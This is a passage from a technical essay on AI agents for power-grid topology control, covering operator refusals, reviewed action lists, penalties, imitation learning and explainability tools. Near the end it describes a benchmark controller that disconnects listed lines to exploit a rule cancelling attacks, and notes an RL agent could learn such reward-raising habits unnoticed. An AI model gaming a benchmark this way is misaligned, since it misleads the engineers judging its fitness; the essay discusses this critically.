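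An agent that considers only present loadings can also propose switching that conflicts with scheduled work. If a maintenance crew is due to take *b* out of service this afternoon, the split at S would then put all 120 MW on *c*, which can carry only 80 MW. Unusual arrangements also make it harder to recover from a later blackout. Operators restore the grid section by section, following plans that assume equipment is in known positions, and each departure from those positions adds switching while power is still out.

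Wear is a weaker reason to refuse any single action, since one operation uses up little of a breaker's life, but it matters when an agent switches constantly. A breaker that operated once an hour would make 8,760 operations a year and could use up its service life within a few years.

Possible forecast errors are a reason to refuse a proposal with a thin margin. The split at S sends five eighths of the transfer through *c*, so *c* reaches its 80 MW limit when the transfer reaches 128 MW, less than 7% above the forecast 120 MW. The split would still be better than a closed coupler, which would put 96 MW on *c*. But above 128 MW the operator would need redispatch anyway, after already spending time on the switching. The DC approximation used in the calculation adds further error. According to NESO, its results are usually within 1–2% of the full alternating-current calculation but can be off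 by as much as about 25%.

### Who checks, and who answers for the result

Any one of these limits may not matter for a given split, but the operator has to validate each departure from the reference topology afresh to find out, which takes time.

The tool by Westerbeck and colleagues can produce topologies faster than operators can complete this validation. Its designers aim to deliver results within 15 minutes, which leaves German planners about half an hour for review. The designers left short-circuit and dynamic-stability calculations to the operators because they judged them too slow to include. In a test on one TSO's grid, covering one moment of one day, 133 topologies passed the tool's own security analysis. Nobody could run the missing studies on more than a few of those in half an hour. Unusual splits are even harder to check. One solution by Donkiewicz and colleagues divided a substation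 into three nodes instead of the customary two, and they acknowledge that operators would struggle to check and trust such topologies in the time available.

A simple inequality puts the operator's position more exactly. Let *s* be the redispatch cost that a split would save, *k* the cost of checking it, *p* the probability that a serious problem remains after the check, and *L* the loss if that problem occurs. The split is worth making only if:

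*s* > *k* + *p* × *L*

If *L* is 5,000 times *s*, then *p* has to be below 1 in 5,000 even when *k* is zero. For a variant that has been in service for years, the operator has some grounds for believing *p* is that low, and *k* is close to zero. For a new split, *k* is large, and half an hour of checking may leave *p* almost unknown. An operator can therefore reasonably refuse a split that is safe.

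Operators are also accountable for the switching they carry out. In a paper on reinforcement learning, Viebahn and colleagues at TenneT and RTE note that operators in a highly regulated industry "must be able to justify control actions". They also expect operators to be averse to rare events with severe consequences, particularly since model errors, measurement errors and scarce data make such events hard to assess. An agent that maximises its average reward can score well despite an occasional disaster. The operator has to explain the disaster, and the agent's high ranking of the action is a poor justification if no one checked the short-circuit current.

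I would not treat accountability as a complete defence, though.

 

Customers pay for redispatch, while a blackout counts against the operator, so the person deciding may be more cautious than the public interest requires. Operators can also have to justify a refusal, since German law requires them to use switching before paying generators to change their output.

### How far better models would help

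Software could take over many of the limits that Gardner and colleagues mark "no". Donkiewicz and colleagues wrote several of them into their optimisation model. It caps the number of switching actions per hour, per switch and per day, and prevents a switch from reversing within a set time. It also counts the switches that differ from their default position and caps that number. For the angle problem at S, the model limits the difference between the two busbars at all times:

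|*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| ≤ *θ*_off

If the plan is to close the coupler in the next time step, a tighter limit replaces *θ*_off. An agent's designers could use the same test to discard any split that an operator could not safely undo.

The sequence and timing of switching can also be calculated. *Optimal Topology Transition* describes a method for choosing the final topology and a safe route to it together, at a slightly higher generation cost. Groeneveld and colleagues showed on TenneT data that an exact algorithm can plan a day's switching under stated constraints, although the only security limit in their model is thermal N-1 loading.

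Slow studies can be done before the shift. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) selected a small set of topologies for different wind and demand conditions and found that using this set lowered generation costs over a simulated year. Specialists could run short-circuit and stability studies on such a set months ahead, and TenneT already has a similar reviewed shortlist. Staff availability and missing data are harder to capture, so operators have to supply that knowledge another way, for instance through the editing tool that Gardner and colleagues built.

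Habit may keep a split out of use even after it has passed every check. Operators don't use a split that nobody has validated, and without use it stays unvalidated. The operator on shift would bear the whole burden of validating it first, while most of the benefit would go to colleagues on later shifts. Refusals that are each sensible at the time can therefore leave the control room with too small a repertoire of switching actions.

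There is little direct evidence that operators refuse unfamiliar switching out of habit alone. Drawing on a survey of about 110 experts, Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* that attitudes to machine learning can swing with the hype around it, so staff may see a new tool as a risk. Their warning was about machine learning in general, not switching. At the German workshops, Donkiewicz and colleagues showed operating staff seven solutions. The staff judged all seven plausible at first assessment, and all seven later passed a full alternating-current flow check. Seven selected cases discussed in a workshop are weak evidence of what the same people would order on a busy night, but they do count against the idea that operators reject whatever a computer proposes.

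### A test to separate the reasons

An operator's refusal is informed when the reason is that the topology would break a limit or that the effort of switching outweighs the benefit. A refusal is based on unfamiliarity alone if the operator would have accepted the topology after using it before, with nothing else about the case changed. An operator may also refuse because no one has fully checked the topology. This falls between the other two kinds of refusal and is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the topology is sound.

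Westerbeck and colleagues came closest to separating these reasons when they asked operators whether they would switch a topology and, if not, why. They wanted to collect constraints, and stated reasons alone cannot establish why an operator refused, since an operator uneasy about an unfamiliar split can nearly always name a limit it might break. A stronger test would vary the operator's familiarity with the topology and the available evidence independently.

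Engineers would first run every relevant study on a set of candidate splits for historical overloads, without time pressure. They would keep some splits that pass every study and some that pass a flow calculation but break another limit. Operators would then judge these cases in a training simulator, in the time they normally have. Random assignment would determine which operators had rehearsed a given split the week before, and which received a file with the full study results. Operators would not be told whether a colleague, a search tool or a reinforcement-learning agent had proposed the split.

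The refusal rates below are invented, to show how the comparison would work.

| Split | Rehearsed? | Study results supplied? | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a hidden limit | No | No | 90% |
| Passes every check | No | No | 60% |
| Passes every check | No | Yes | 25% |
| Passes every check | Yes | Yes | 10% |

The drop from 90% to 60% would mean that operators can partly detect hidden trouble without the studies. The next drop, from 60% to 25%, would be due to missing evidence, which better software or earlier studies could supply. Only the last 15 points, from 25% to 10%, would be due to unfamiliarity. Engineers would follow up the remaining refusals, because an operator may know of a constraint that the studies left out. If so, they would count that refusal as informed and add the constraint to the list.

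An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 97 independent judgements in each group. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real number would be higher. Several TSOs would probably have to take part.

The test also needs data that researchers rarely have. Years of switching logs, matched to shift rosters and grid conditions, would show which splits each operator already knew. The engineers would need substation layouts that mark which switches lack remote control, along with protection settings, breaker ratings and dynamic generator models. Maintenance schedules, staffing records and restoration plans would cover the operational limits. To judge the effect of forecast errors, the engineers would need the forecasts available at each decision and the flows that followed. *InnOpTEM* found some of the required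 inputs missing from the TSOs' current planning data, and Donkiewicz and colleagues could not publish the grid data they used, so the TSOs would have to run much of this test themselves.

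## The case for limiting agents to familiar actions

An operator on shift rarely has time to validate a new substation split, so on this view an agent should propose a topological action only if operators already know it or have approved it in advance. TSO staff could do the validation beforehand, and the agent would still help by quickly finding which approved action suits the current flows.

Limiting agents to familiar actions reduces the burden of checking that makes refusal reasonable. Suppose specialists need four hours to run every study on a split. If operators then use the split twenty times, the checking averages 12 minutes per use, and the operator on shift does none of it. If an agent proposes a split only once, checking it still takes the full four hours.

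Designers can limit an agent to familiar actions in four ways. They can give it a list of reviewed actions, penalise complicated plans, train it on operators' past decisions, or make it choose redispatch unless switching is clearly better. Only the list guarantees that someone has examined an action before the agent proposes it.

### GridOptions and its reviewed shortlist

TenneT has used a reviewed list of actions in GridOptions, a tool that relies on search and optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. Its first version, which Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool*, covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with little spare capacity. Cheap land there has attracted many solar parks, so operators face unfamiliar flow patterns. They use the tool to plan the next day's switching in the evening, when they can wait about an hour for an answer.

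The tool outputs a set of strategies, each specifying a topology for every hour of the day. A strategy may keep one split in place all day or move between several. The designers excluded any topology that has more than three open couplers or leaves a busbar in a split substation with fewer than two lines or transformers.

To save time, GridOptions first discards topologies in which a single outage would break the grid into islands. It then calculates the flows for every remaining topology in every hour of the forecast, with all equipment in service and after each outage, using the DC approximation to make this fast enough.

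The next step keeps the topologies that stay usable for longest. For each hour, the program finds the topologies that cause no overload and counts how many consecutive hours each one remains safe. It selects the longest-lasting topology first. It then finds the hour that the fewest selected topologies cover, picks the longest-lasting one available there, and repeats this until every hour has a minimum number of options. A topology that is safe for only three hours can therefore still be selected if few others work in those hours. The designers call this "Tetris selection", after the block-fitting game.

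The program then joins the selected topologies into strategies. It builds a graph in which each node is a topology at a certain hour and each link leads to a topology for the following hour. Every link has a cost, a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the highest loading with everything in service
- the worst N-1 loading
- whether the topology changes
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching needed for the change

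Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, then finds the path through the day with the lowest weighted total. No single set of weights is correct, so the program draws many sets at random and keeps the best few paths for each. It also adds every topology that could stay in place for the whole day.

That still produces too many strategies for a person to read. The program groups them by the substations they use, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best strategy on each objective, the best on average, and several with the fewest changes. This leaves about 20 to 30 strategies for the day. TenneT's operational software checks these with a full alternating-current calculation. A dashboard shows the operator the loadings, the substations to switch and the open couplers for each hour, and marks equipment that staff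 cannot switch remotely. One of the strategies keeps every coupler closed all day, and operators prefer it whenever it is feasible.

However, TenneT did not give its operators a new set of strategies every day. Viebahn and colleagues explain that the flow calculations at the start and end of the process could keep operators waiting too long. They add that daily sets could overload operators, who have to understand each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it. At 20 to 30 strategies a day, operators might have had to study as many as 900 in a month.

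The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of strategies. The team runs the search and selection steps offline, on a large set of past days. Each evening, the tool only checks the listed strategies against the new forecast and displays the results. The team revises the list about once a month, after reviewing new candidates with operators. The restriction seems to leave useful options, since relatively simple strategies could often lower the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

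Computing time has become a weaker reason for a fixed list. In April 2026, TenneT had a new grid-analysis platform that made its standard security processes at least ten times faster, according to IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026). Groeneveld and colleagues found all the best trade-offs for a congested day in under three minutes, although calculating the flows beforehand took substantial time. Neither advance helps operators understand a strategy faster, and the effort this takes is now the main argument for a fixed list.

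A reinforcement-learning agent could use such a list too. Its designers would set the probability of every unlisted action to zero. But they would have to list whole topologies rather than individual splits, because most agents change one substation at a time and could combine approved splits into a topology nobody has approved. With one approved split at each of nine substations, an agent could reach 129 topologies with one to three open couplers, and operators would have reviewed only the nine with one open coupler. The agent should also train with the list it will use in the control room. Otherwise it may learn to make a first split that helps only when an unlisted second one follows.

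Capping the complexity of an agent's actions restricts it much less than limiting it to a reviewed list. In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) trained reinforcement-learning agents on historical TenneT data. The agents could choose among about 100,000 predefined topologies, each changing at most three substations. No operator could be familiar with all of these topologies, even though each is fairly simple.

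### Putting a price on complexity

Designers can also allow a wide set of actions but penalize complicated plans. Groeneveld and colleagues quantify TenneT's four criteria for a day's plan *s* as the worst N-1 loading *LF₁*(*s*), the greatest depth *d*(*s*), the number of topology changes *w*(*s*) and the hours away from the reference topology *z*(*s*).

A designer could add these up into a single objective and look for the plan with the lowest total:

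*J*(*s*) = *LF₁*(*s*) + *β* × *d*(*s*) + *γ* × *w*(*s*) + *δ* × *z*(*s*)

The weights convert complexity into percentage points of line loading. If *β* is 3, an extra open coupler is worthwhile only if it lowers the worst loading by more than 3 points, other things being equal.

In an invented example, Plan A opens one coupler for eight hours and then closes it. Plan B opens up to three couplers, changes the topology five times and never returns to the reference. The light weights in the table are *β* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 0.1, and the heavy ones are *β* = 3, *γ* = 2 and *δ* = 0.25.

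| Plan | Worst N-1 loading | Depth | Changes | Hours away | *J*, light weights | *J*, heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 1 | 2 | 8 | 99.8 | 105 |
| B | 82% | 3 | 5 | 24 | 92.4 | 107 |

Plan B wins under the light weights because its extra 14 points of margin outweigh its complexity, but plan A wins under the heavy weights. The grid is the same in both columns, so whoever sets the weights in effect chooses the plan.

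Penalty weights can also be too high. Suppose that staying in the reference topology all day gives a worst N-1 loading of 110%. This option scores 110, because it has no complexity to penalise. If the designer raises the weights to *β* = 5, *γ* = 4 and *δ* = 0.5, plan A scores 113, and the program recommends the reference topology despite its overload. That could be acceptable if redispatch follows as a separate step, which is why the genetic search tool by Westerbeck and colleagues treats line limits as soft. An agent that can only switch needs the 100% limit as a fixed constraint, with the penalties used only to rank the plans that meet it.

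Groeneveld and colleagues use no weights. Their exact algorithm, which involves no learning, returns every plan that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on another. They tested it on one highly congested day from TenneT's records. In the reference topology, the worst N-1 loading was at or above 100% in every hour, so no plan could stay below 100% if it spent even an hour there. A heavy penalty on hours away from the reference would therefore have worked against security. Secure plans could still be simple in other ways, as some never had more than two couplers open and some needed only a single change.

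Their results also show that complexity and familiarity differ. The algorithm found 83 trade-offs among the four measures and almost 164 million plans that achieved them, an average of about two million plans per trade-off. Plans with the same four scores can use quite different splits. An operator could choose a plan built from splits they already know without scoring worse on any of the four measures, but the measures give no reason to prefer that plan.

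To favour familiar splits, the designer would need to add a term, such as a penalty for each split that is not on the operators' list. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) describes an optimisation method that does something similar. It scores a topology higher if it contains switching actions that an operator wants. The tests used formulas in place of an operator's feedback, so they do not show whether the method can capture what real operators prefer.

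In reinforcement learning, the penalties go into the reward. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025) trained a series of agents on a simulated grid of five substations, varying the weights on three rewards: one for spare line capacity, one that fell as more substations departed from the default, and one that fell as switching became more frequent. When lines failed at random up to twice a day, the penalised agents kept the grid running for 97.7% of an episode on average, while agents rewarded only for line capacity did so for 58.6%.

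The comparison is biased towards the penalised agents because the researchers trained several in each run and reported the one that survived longest. They also tested on only two week-long scenarios. Zetto and colleagues got a contrary result when they tested a composite reward on a larger grid, so it remains unclear whether these penalties make an agent more or less capable.

The penalties can also conflict. Lautenbacher and colleagues found that agents which switched less sometimes spent longer away from the default topology, because they left splits in place. An operator who wants a quick return to the default topology has to accept more switching.

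### Learning from what operators did

An agent could also learn from records of operators' decisions through imitation learning, in which a program learns to predict the action an operator would take in a given grid state. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) proposed this for RTE in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*. They expected operators to accept the suggestions more readily because the program would suggest actions that operators had already taken. They also hoped to capture knowledge that isn't recorded in any database. For example, operators rarely use a breaker they know is in poor condition, and a program trained on their decisions would learn to avoid it too.

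RTE had archived the state of the French grid every five minutes since November 2011, producing about 485,000 snapshots. But the archive did not record the reasons for switching actions. An operator might have opened a coupler to relieve an overload, to allow maintenance, or to test whether the breaker still worked.

Donnot and colleagues tried to recover the reasons for past switching by calculating what would have happened without it. Suppose the coupler at substation S was closed at nine in the morning and open at noon. The program takes the nine o'clock topology, applies the generation and demand recorded at noon, and recalculates the flows. If line *c* is now overloaded, something that changed during the morning must have protected it. The program then tests whether any one of the morning's changes removes the overload by itself.

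For the first half of 2012, this method produced 81,476 situations in which the grid would have been in trouble. Of these, 17,587 (about 22%) could each be explained by a single change, and they contained 3,266 distinct remedial actions. The researchers left out the N-1 rule because checking it would have required about 10,000 times as many calculations. They counted a line as stressed if it exceeded 95% of its limit with everything in service. Operators switch largely to satisfy the N-1 rule, so the method probably missed many of their decisions. It can also count a change as a remedy for an overload when the operator made it for another reason.

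Even a perfect record would not make every action familiar to every operator. The 3,266 actions came from all over France, and an operator in Lille may never have seen a split that colleagues in Marseille use every week. Donnot and colleagues had also not yet trained a program to imitate the operators. They planned to do so and then improve it with reinforcement learning, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo, which learned Go first from human games and then by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning could lead the program away from the operators' habits unless its designers kept the list of recorded actions fixed.

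In most later work described as imitation learning, agents copy other programs, as did the agents that van der Sar and colleagues surveyed. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, used two rule-based programs as the experts. One picks the action with the lowest simulated loading, and the other also considers the loss of certain lines. On the 14-substation test grid, a neural network trained on their choices completed 96.3% of days without help, while the two programs completed 99.7% and 100%. De Jong and colleagues point out that imitation leaves less uncertainty about what an agent will do. That helps operators only if they already know how the imitated program behaves.

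Two more recent studies also use a program as the expert. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) learns from scores for all the workable actions in a situation, not just the one the expert program chose, and it outperforms that program. *Reinforcement Learning versus Optimization for Optimal Transmission Switching* (2026) first trains a line-switching agent on solutions from an optimisation solver, then uses reinforcement learning. This made the agent hundreds of times faster than the solver. Neither study gives any reason to expect that operators would find its agent's proposals familiar.

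In *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, a developer's blog post, Dang describes an assistant under development that is meant to learn from operators. It grew out of a 2023 challenge run by RTE and the Paris region. The assistant suggests three actions, and the operator's decision to accept, change or discard them becomes further training data. The post gives a target of at least 70% operator acceptance but no measured rate. The assistant would also train on scores derived from simulation, so it would learn only partly from operators. Dang mentions that operators' behaviour drifts over time. A program trained on old decisions can therefore become out of date even about which actions are familiar.

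### Preferring redispatch unless switching is clearly better

An agent can also rely more on redispatch, which operators know well. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, built an early version of this approach by pairing a reinforcement-learning agent for switching with an optimiser for redispatch. When a line was overloaded, the system simulated both remedies and used whichever lowered the highest line loading more. If neither was enough, it combined them.

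The researchers then added a preference, *α*, which the operator can set between 0 and 1. At 0 the system uses only redispatch, and at 1 only switching. At low values it switches only if the benefit over redispatch is substantial. Suppose switching would bring the worst line down to 92% of its limit and redispatch would bring it down to 95%. A neutral system would switch, but one with a low *α* would pay the generators for redispatch because the three-point gain from switching is too small.

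They tested five settings on about 245 congested days in a simulated grid of 118 substations. The table gives remaining overloads as a share of those that occur if nobody acts. It gives switching relative to the switching-only setting and redispatch relative to the redispatch-only setting.

| *α* | Remaining overloads | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
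| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

At *α* = 0.25, the system did less than 3% as much switching as the switching-only version, yet it left about 30% less overload than redispatch alone. It saved little redispatch. Most of the saving in redispatch came between 0.25 and 0.5, where switching increased twentyfold. Equal steps in *α* have very unequal effects, so an operator who wanted a moderate amount of switching would have to find the right value by trial and error.

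A test of forecast errors gives some support to this caution. Fuxjäger and colleagues planned switching actions for one forecast, then changed the wind generation by 10% or 25%. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced the overloads, but a small share made them far worse than doing nothing. Redispatch plans were not tested in the same way, so they may be just as sensitive to forecast errors.

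The setting controls how often the agent switches, but the agent may still choose a split that no operator has seen. To keep the agent to familiar actions, a TSO would need to combine the setting with a reviewed list of actions. Preferring less switching also costs money, and in Germany it would conflict with the legal priority for switching.

### When the flows outgrow the list

All four methods rely to some degree on past practice, which developed under flows that are now changing. Operators in the area that GridOptions covers learned their splits before the solar parks were built, so a familiar split may no longer work.

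At substation S from the earlier example, operators know one split, with *a* and *c* on the first busbar and *b* and *d* on the second. Suppose a new solar park now feeds 40 MW into S through the first busbar, so G has to send only 80 MW for T to receive its 120 MW. With the coupler closed, *c* still carries 90 MW, above its 80 MW limit. The familiar split used to bring *c* down to 75 MW, but now leaves it at 85 MW because the solar power enters on the same busbar. If the operator first moves the solar park to the second busbar and then opens the coupler, *c* carries 65 MW and *d* carries 55 MW, both well within their limits. An agent restricted to the familiar split could not propose this new configuration.

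El Manyari and colleagues provide some evidence that fixed switching strategies do worse than reinforcement-learning agents on a real grid. They compared their agents with four fixed strategies: keeping the reference topology, making a known change at one substation, disconnecting a particular line, and making both of those changes together. On all 31 test days from the same period as the training data, the agents found a plan that kept the worst N-1 loading below 100%. On 181 later days they did so more than 75% of the time, which was still more often than the fixed strategies did.

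But this is a harsh test of familiar actions. There were only four fixed strategies, each ran unchanged all day, and nobody revised them over the 181 days. A shortlist like TenneT's would have offered more choice and gone through several reviews. The agents' success rate also fell on the later days, so an agent can become outdated too if its designers don't retrain it.

Supporters of a list can answer that the list can change. Under TenneT's arrangement, the search covers far more topologies than operators ever see, and the monthly review determines which of them to add. A reinforcement-learning agent could do this search offline, where it could try any split and nobody would have to respond within minutes. Donkiewicz and colleagues ran their optimisation hour by hour on 71 past operating days, which suggests how much material a review could draw on.

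Operators can also extend a list themselves. The editing tool by Gardner and colleagues lets the user confirm, change, add or forbid a topological action and then rerun the optimisation. In a demonstration on a test grid, the final schedule used a topology that was missing from the software's original list and came from editing one of its splits by hand.

Review also has limits. A split that would help today may wait a month for the next meeting, and longer if specialists have to study it first. A search over recent days finds remedies for recent weather, so it may not find a useful winter split until the winter is half over. Reviewers also have to remove strategies, because operators can remember only so many and because a new line or a replaced breaker may invalidate the earlier studies. If reviewers approve only strategies that resemble those already in use, the list will grow without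 helping operators handle new flows any better.

A TSO could check for this by running an unrestricted search on the same days and comparing its best result with that of the best listed strategy. At S, the listed split leaves *c* at 106% of its limit, while moving the solar park first would bring it to 81%. If a gap like that keeps appearing, the split that causes it should go to the next review.

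## The case for justifying novel actions

Some researchers would let an agent propose any split, however unfamiliar, instead of holding it to a reviewed list, provided it can justify the split to the operator on shift. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, argue that operators cannot accept decisions they do not understand, and they call explainability a critical requirement for deployment. They assume this and did not test it on operators.

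Under the earlier inequality, *s* > *k* + *p* × *L*, a justification gives the operator a better reason to switch only if it lowers *k*, the cost of checking the split, or *p*, the probability that a serious problem remains after the check. A justification that does neither may still make the operator more comfortable.

### Whether an action works, and why the agent chose it

Suppose an agent proposes splitting substation S so that line *a* is paired with *c* and *b* with *d*. An engineer can verify the action with a contingency study, comparing the flows before and after the split. The result is the same whether a colleague, a search tool or a reinforcement-learning agent proposed it.

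Explaining the agent's choice is a different task. It means finding which inputs led the neural network to rank this split above the others. Perhaps the agent chose it because *c* was at 112.5% of its limit and similar splits had kept the grid running in training. Even if that explanation were accurate, it would not show whether the grid would survive the loss of *a*.

The word "counterfactual" is used for both tasks, so they are easy to confuse. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) provides evidence about corrective actions by comparing what happens to a simulated grid with and without them. In one episode, doing nothing led to ten automatic line disconnections and a collapse, while a planner's early actions brought the loadings back below the overload threshold. The paper's diagrams keep every substation and line in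 the same place, so a reader can see what the action changed.

Marzari and colleagues instead plan to study the agent with counterfactuals, changing its inputs and observing how its decisions change. At S, this might show that the agent would have done nothing if G had been sending only 100 MW, because *c* would then have been at 94% of its limit. An operator would learn roughly where the agent starts to act, but not whether the split is safe at 120 MW. Using the method on power grids is still only a plan, and Marzari and colleagues cite a survey that found existing counterfactual techniques for reinforcement learning to be limited.

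To decide on a single split, the operator mainly needs to verify its effects. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* describes an assistant designed for this. The operator can run each candidate it proposes through a load-flow simulation before confirming one, but never sees why the neural network preferred it.

### How ExpertOp4Grid maps an overload

ExpertOp4Grid, an open-source program from RTE, adds a physical reason to the simulated result. It uses rules and simulation and, according to RTE, needs no training. The user gives it an overloaded line, termed the "line to cut".

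The program simulates the grid without that line and records how the flow on every other line changes. It draws the changes as an overflow graph, in which substations are points and lines are arrows. The overloaded line is black. Lines that lose flow along with it form the constrained path, in blue, and lines that pick up the diverted power form loop paths, in coral. The ExpertOp4Grid release notes for early 2026 describe two changes that make the graph easier to read. An arrow's width is now proportional to the change in flow, and the program greys out any separate part of the graph that contains no overload.

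Cutting *c* removes 90 MW from it and adds 90 MW to *d*. Lines *a* and *b* don't change, because the whole transfer still passes through them. The graph would therefore show one thick black arrow and one thick coral arrow, both starting at S. An operator could see from this that *d* is the alternative route and that S is where to steer power towards it.

### From the map to a ranked list

A newer recommender, built on ExpertOp4Grid principles, starts from an outage. It simulates the loss of the chosen equipment, builds an overflow graph for the overloads that follow, and uses the graph to filter a file of possible actions. Its rules, which come from operators' expertise, treat four types of action differently:

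| Action | Where the recommender looks | What raises an action's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting a line | Lines out of service on a loop path | A small voltage-angle difference between the line's ends |
| Disconnecting a line | Lines on the constrained path | Diverting enough power to relieve the overload without overloading another line |
| Splitting a substation | Hubs of the graph and substations on the constrained path | Separating lines whose flows change in opposite directions |
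| Merging two busbars | Split substations on a loop path | An angle difference that would drive power towards the loop path |

For reconnecting and merging, the program also discards places where the diverted flow is less than 10% of the largest flow change on the graph. For disconnecting, it calculates the smallest diversion that would clear the worst overload and the largest that the other lines could absorb. The score peaks four fifths of the way from the smaller figure to the larger and is negative outside that range.

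A high score under the merging rule does not establish that an action is safe. The rule ranks an open coupler higher when the angle difference across it is larger, because closing the coupler would then move more power in the useful direction. But a large difference can also prevent the coupler from closing, as at S after the loss of *a*, so the operator has to check separately whether it can close.

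For a split at the upstream end of an overload, the score of a busbar is:

score = (*N* − other changes) / (all changes) × (*N* − *P*)

*N* is the total size of the negative flow changes on lines leaving the busbar, and *P* is the total size of the positive ones. If *c* and *d* are on different busbars, the busbar with *c* has *N* = 90 and *P* = 0, so it scores 90. If they share a busbar, *N* and *P* are both 90 and the score is zero.

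Four of the eight arrangements at S separate *c* from *d*, and all four score 90. Two are the good splits found earlier. The third leaves *c* alone on its busbar, which effectively disconnects it, and the fourth does the same to *d*. The formula gives all four the same score because *a* and *b* show no change on the graph, so which busbar they are on doesn't affect the result.

The original program settles such cases by simulating the top-ranked topologies and giving each a second score, which RTE defines as follows:

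| Score | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 4 | Solves all overloads |
| 3 | Solves only the overload in question |
| 2 | Partly solves it |
| 1 | Solves it but worsens other overloads |
| 0 | Fails |

At S, the two good splits would score 4. Leaving *c* alone would score 1, because *d* would then carry 120 MW against a limit of 100 MW. Leaving *d* alone would score 0. The program also lists the flow on the overloaded line before and after each action, any lines with new or worse overloads, and any change in generation or in the demand supplied. The ExpertOp4Grid documentation describes a similar case on the grid from the 2019 competition. One rearrangement cleared an overload between substations 4 and 5, a second cleared it but overloaded another line, and a third had no useful effect.

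The software package *T2.1 deep expert* has an agent search only the actions that ExpertOp4Grid suggests, rather than all possible actions. The operator could then see each suggestion with its overflow graph and simulated flows. These would justify the action on physical grounds, but they would not explain why the agent picked it from the suggestions.

### What a simulated comparison leaves out

A score of 4 for the split at S means only that no line is overloaded while everything is in service. Losing *a* or *b* would still overload one of the remaining lines. The original program analyzes one overloaded line at one moment. The newer one simulates each remedy on the grid as it stands after the chosen outage, so it shows that the remedy helps in that case. Establishing N-1 security also requires simulating all the other outages on the new topology.

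To save time, the ExpertOp4Grid recommender also switches off the voltage control of transformers and shunts (devices that raise or lower local voltage) in its what-if simulations. An operator worried about voltage would need to repeat the calculation with that control active. Short-circuit currents, stability and the other limits that a flow calculation leaves out need separate studies.

A simulation can also contain a rule that has no counterpart on a real grid, as in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a controller for a 118-substation grid, built for the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, a successor to the 2023 edition of RTE's competition. The controller uses optimisation and short simulations, with no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of the 208 week-long scenarios in the final test.

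The benchmark's opponent attacks by disconnecting lines, which it picks from a fixed list for each of three regions. If any line on a region's list is already out of service, the benchmark cancels the attack. The controller therefore keeps one listed line per region disconnected whenever loadings allow. In 764 local runs, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed scenarios from 679 to 706.

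On a real grid, disconnecting the three lines would remove three alternative routes without preventing any storms, although those figures alone make it look like sound practice. Krame Kadurha and colleagues say that the benefit depends on the benchmark's rule, which they could explain because they had designed the tactic themselves. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on the same benchmark might also learn to leave those lines open because doing so would raise its reward, but nobody would have recorded the reason.

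More simulations under the same rules would not expose such a habit. An explanation of the agent's policy might, if it showed that the agent opened lines even when no overload was near. So policy explanations have a use that verification can't replace, mainly for the engineers who decide whether an agent is fit for the control room.

### Copying an agent into a decision tree

A neural network's actions are hard to explain, usually because the network has too many parameters for anyone to follow. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) tried to avoid this problem by training a decision tree to imitate a reinforcement-learning agent. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each leading to another test or to a leaf that names an action.

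They first trained a PPO agent on the simulated 14-substation grid, with 219 actions to choose from. They then ran the agent and kept the states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each of these states, they sampled three actions using the agent's probabilities. Standard software used these examples to build a tree with 100 leaves and up to 18 tests in a row.

The agent used 149 of its 219 actions in these states, but it chose two far more often than the others. It used one rearrangement of substation 8 about 2,700 times and one of substation 3 about 1,540 times. Predicting the agent's choice was therefore fairly easy, since the tree mostly had to learn when to use one or the other. The tree's prediction matched the agent's top choice in 78.3% of test states and was among the agent's top three in 99.9%. The 78.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting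 the most common action would also have matched the agent in many states.

Dmitruka and Freivalds then let each program run the grid for 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Program | Episodes completed | Mean survival (steps of 6,048) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3 | 1,584 |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 | 4,728 |

Surprisingly, the copy beat the original by 22 episodes. One likely reason is that the agent had not finished learning. Its probabilities were still spread over several actions, so it sometimes took an inferior one, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Having the agent always take its most probable action would show how much of the gap this explains. The result shows that a readable controller need not perform worse than the network it came from, at least on a small grid without an opponent.

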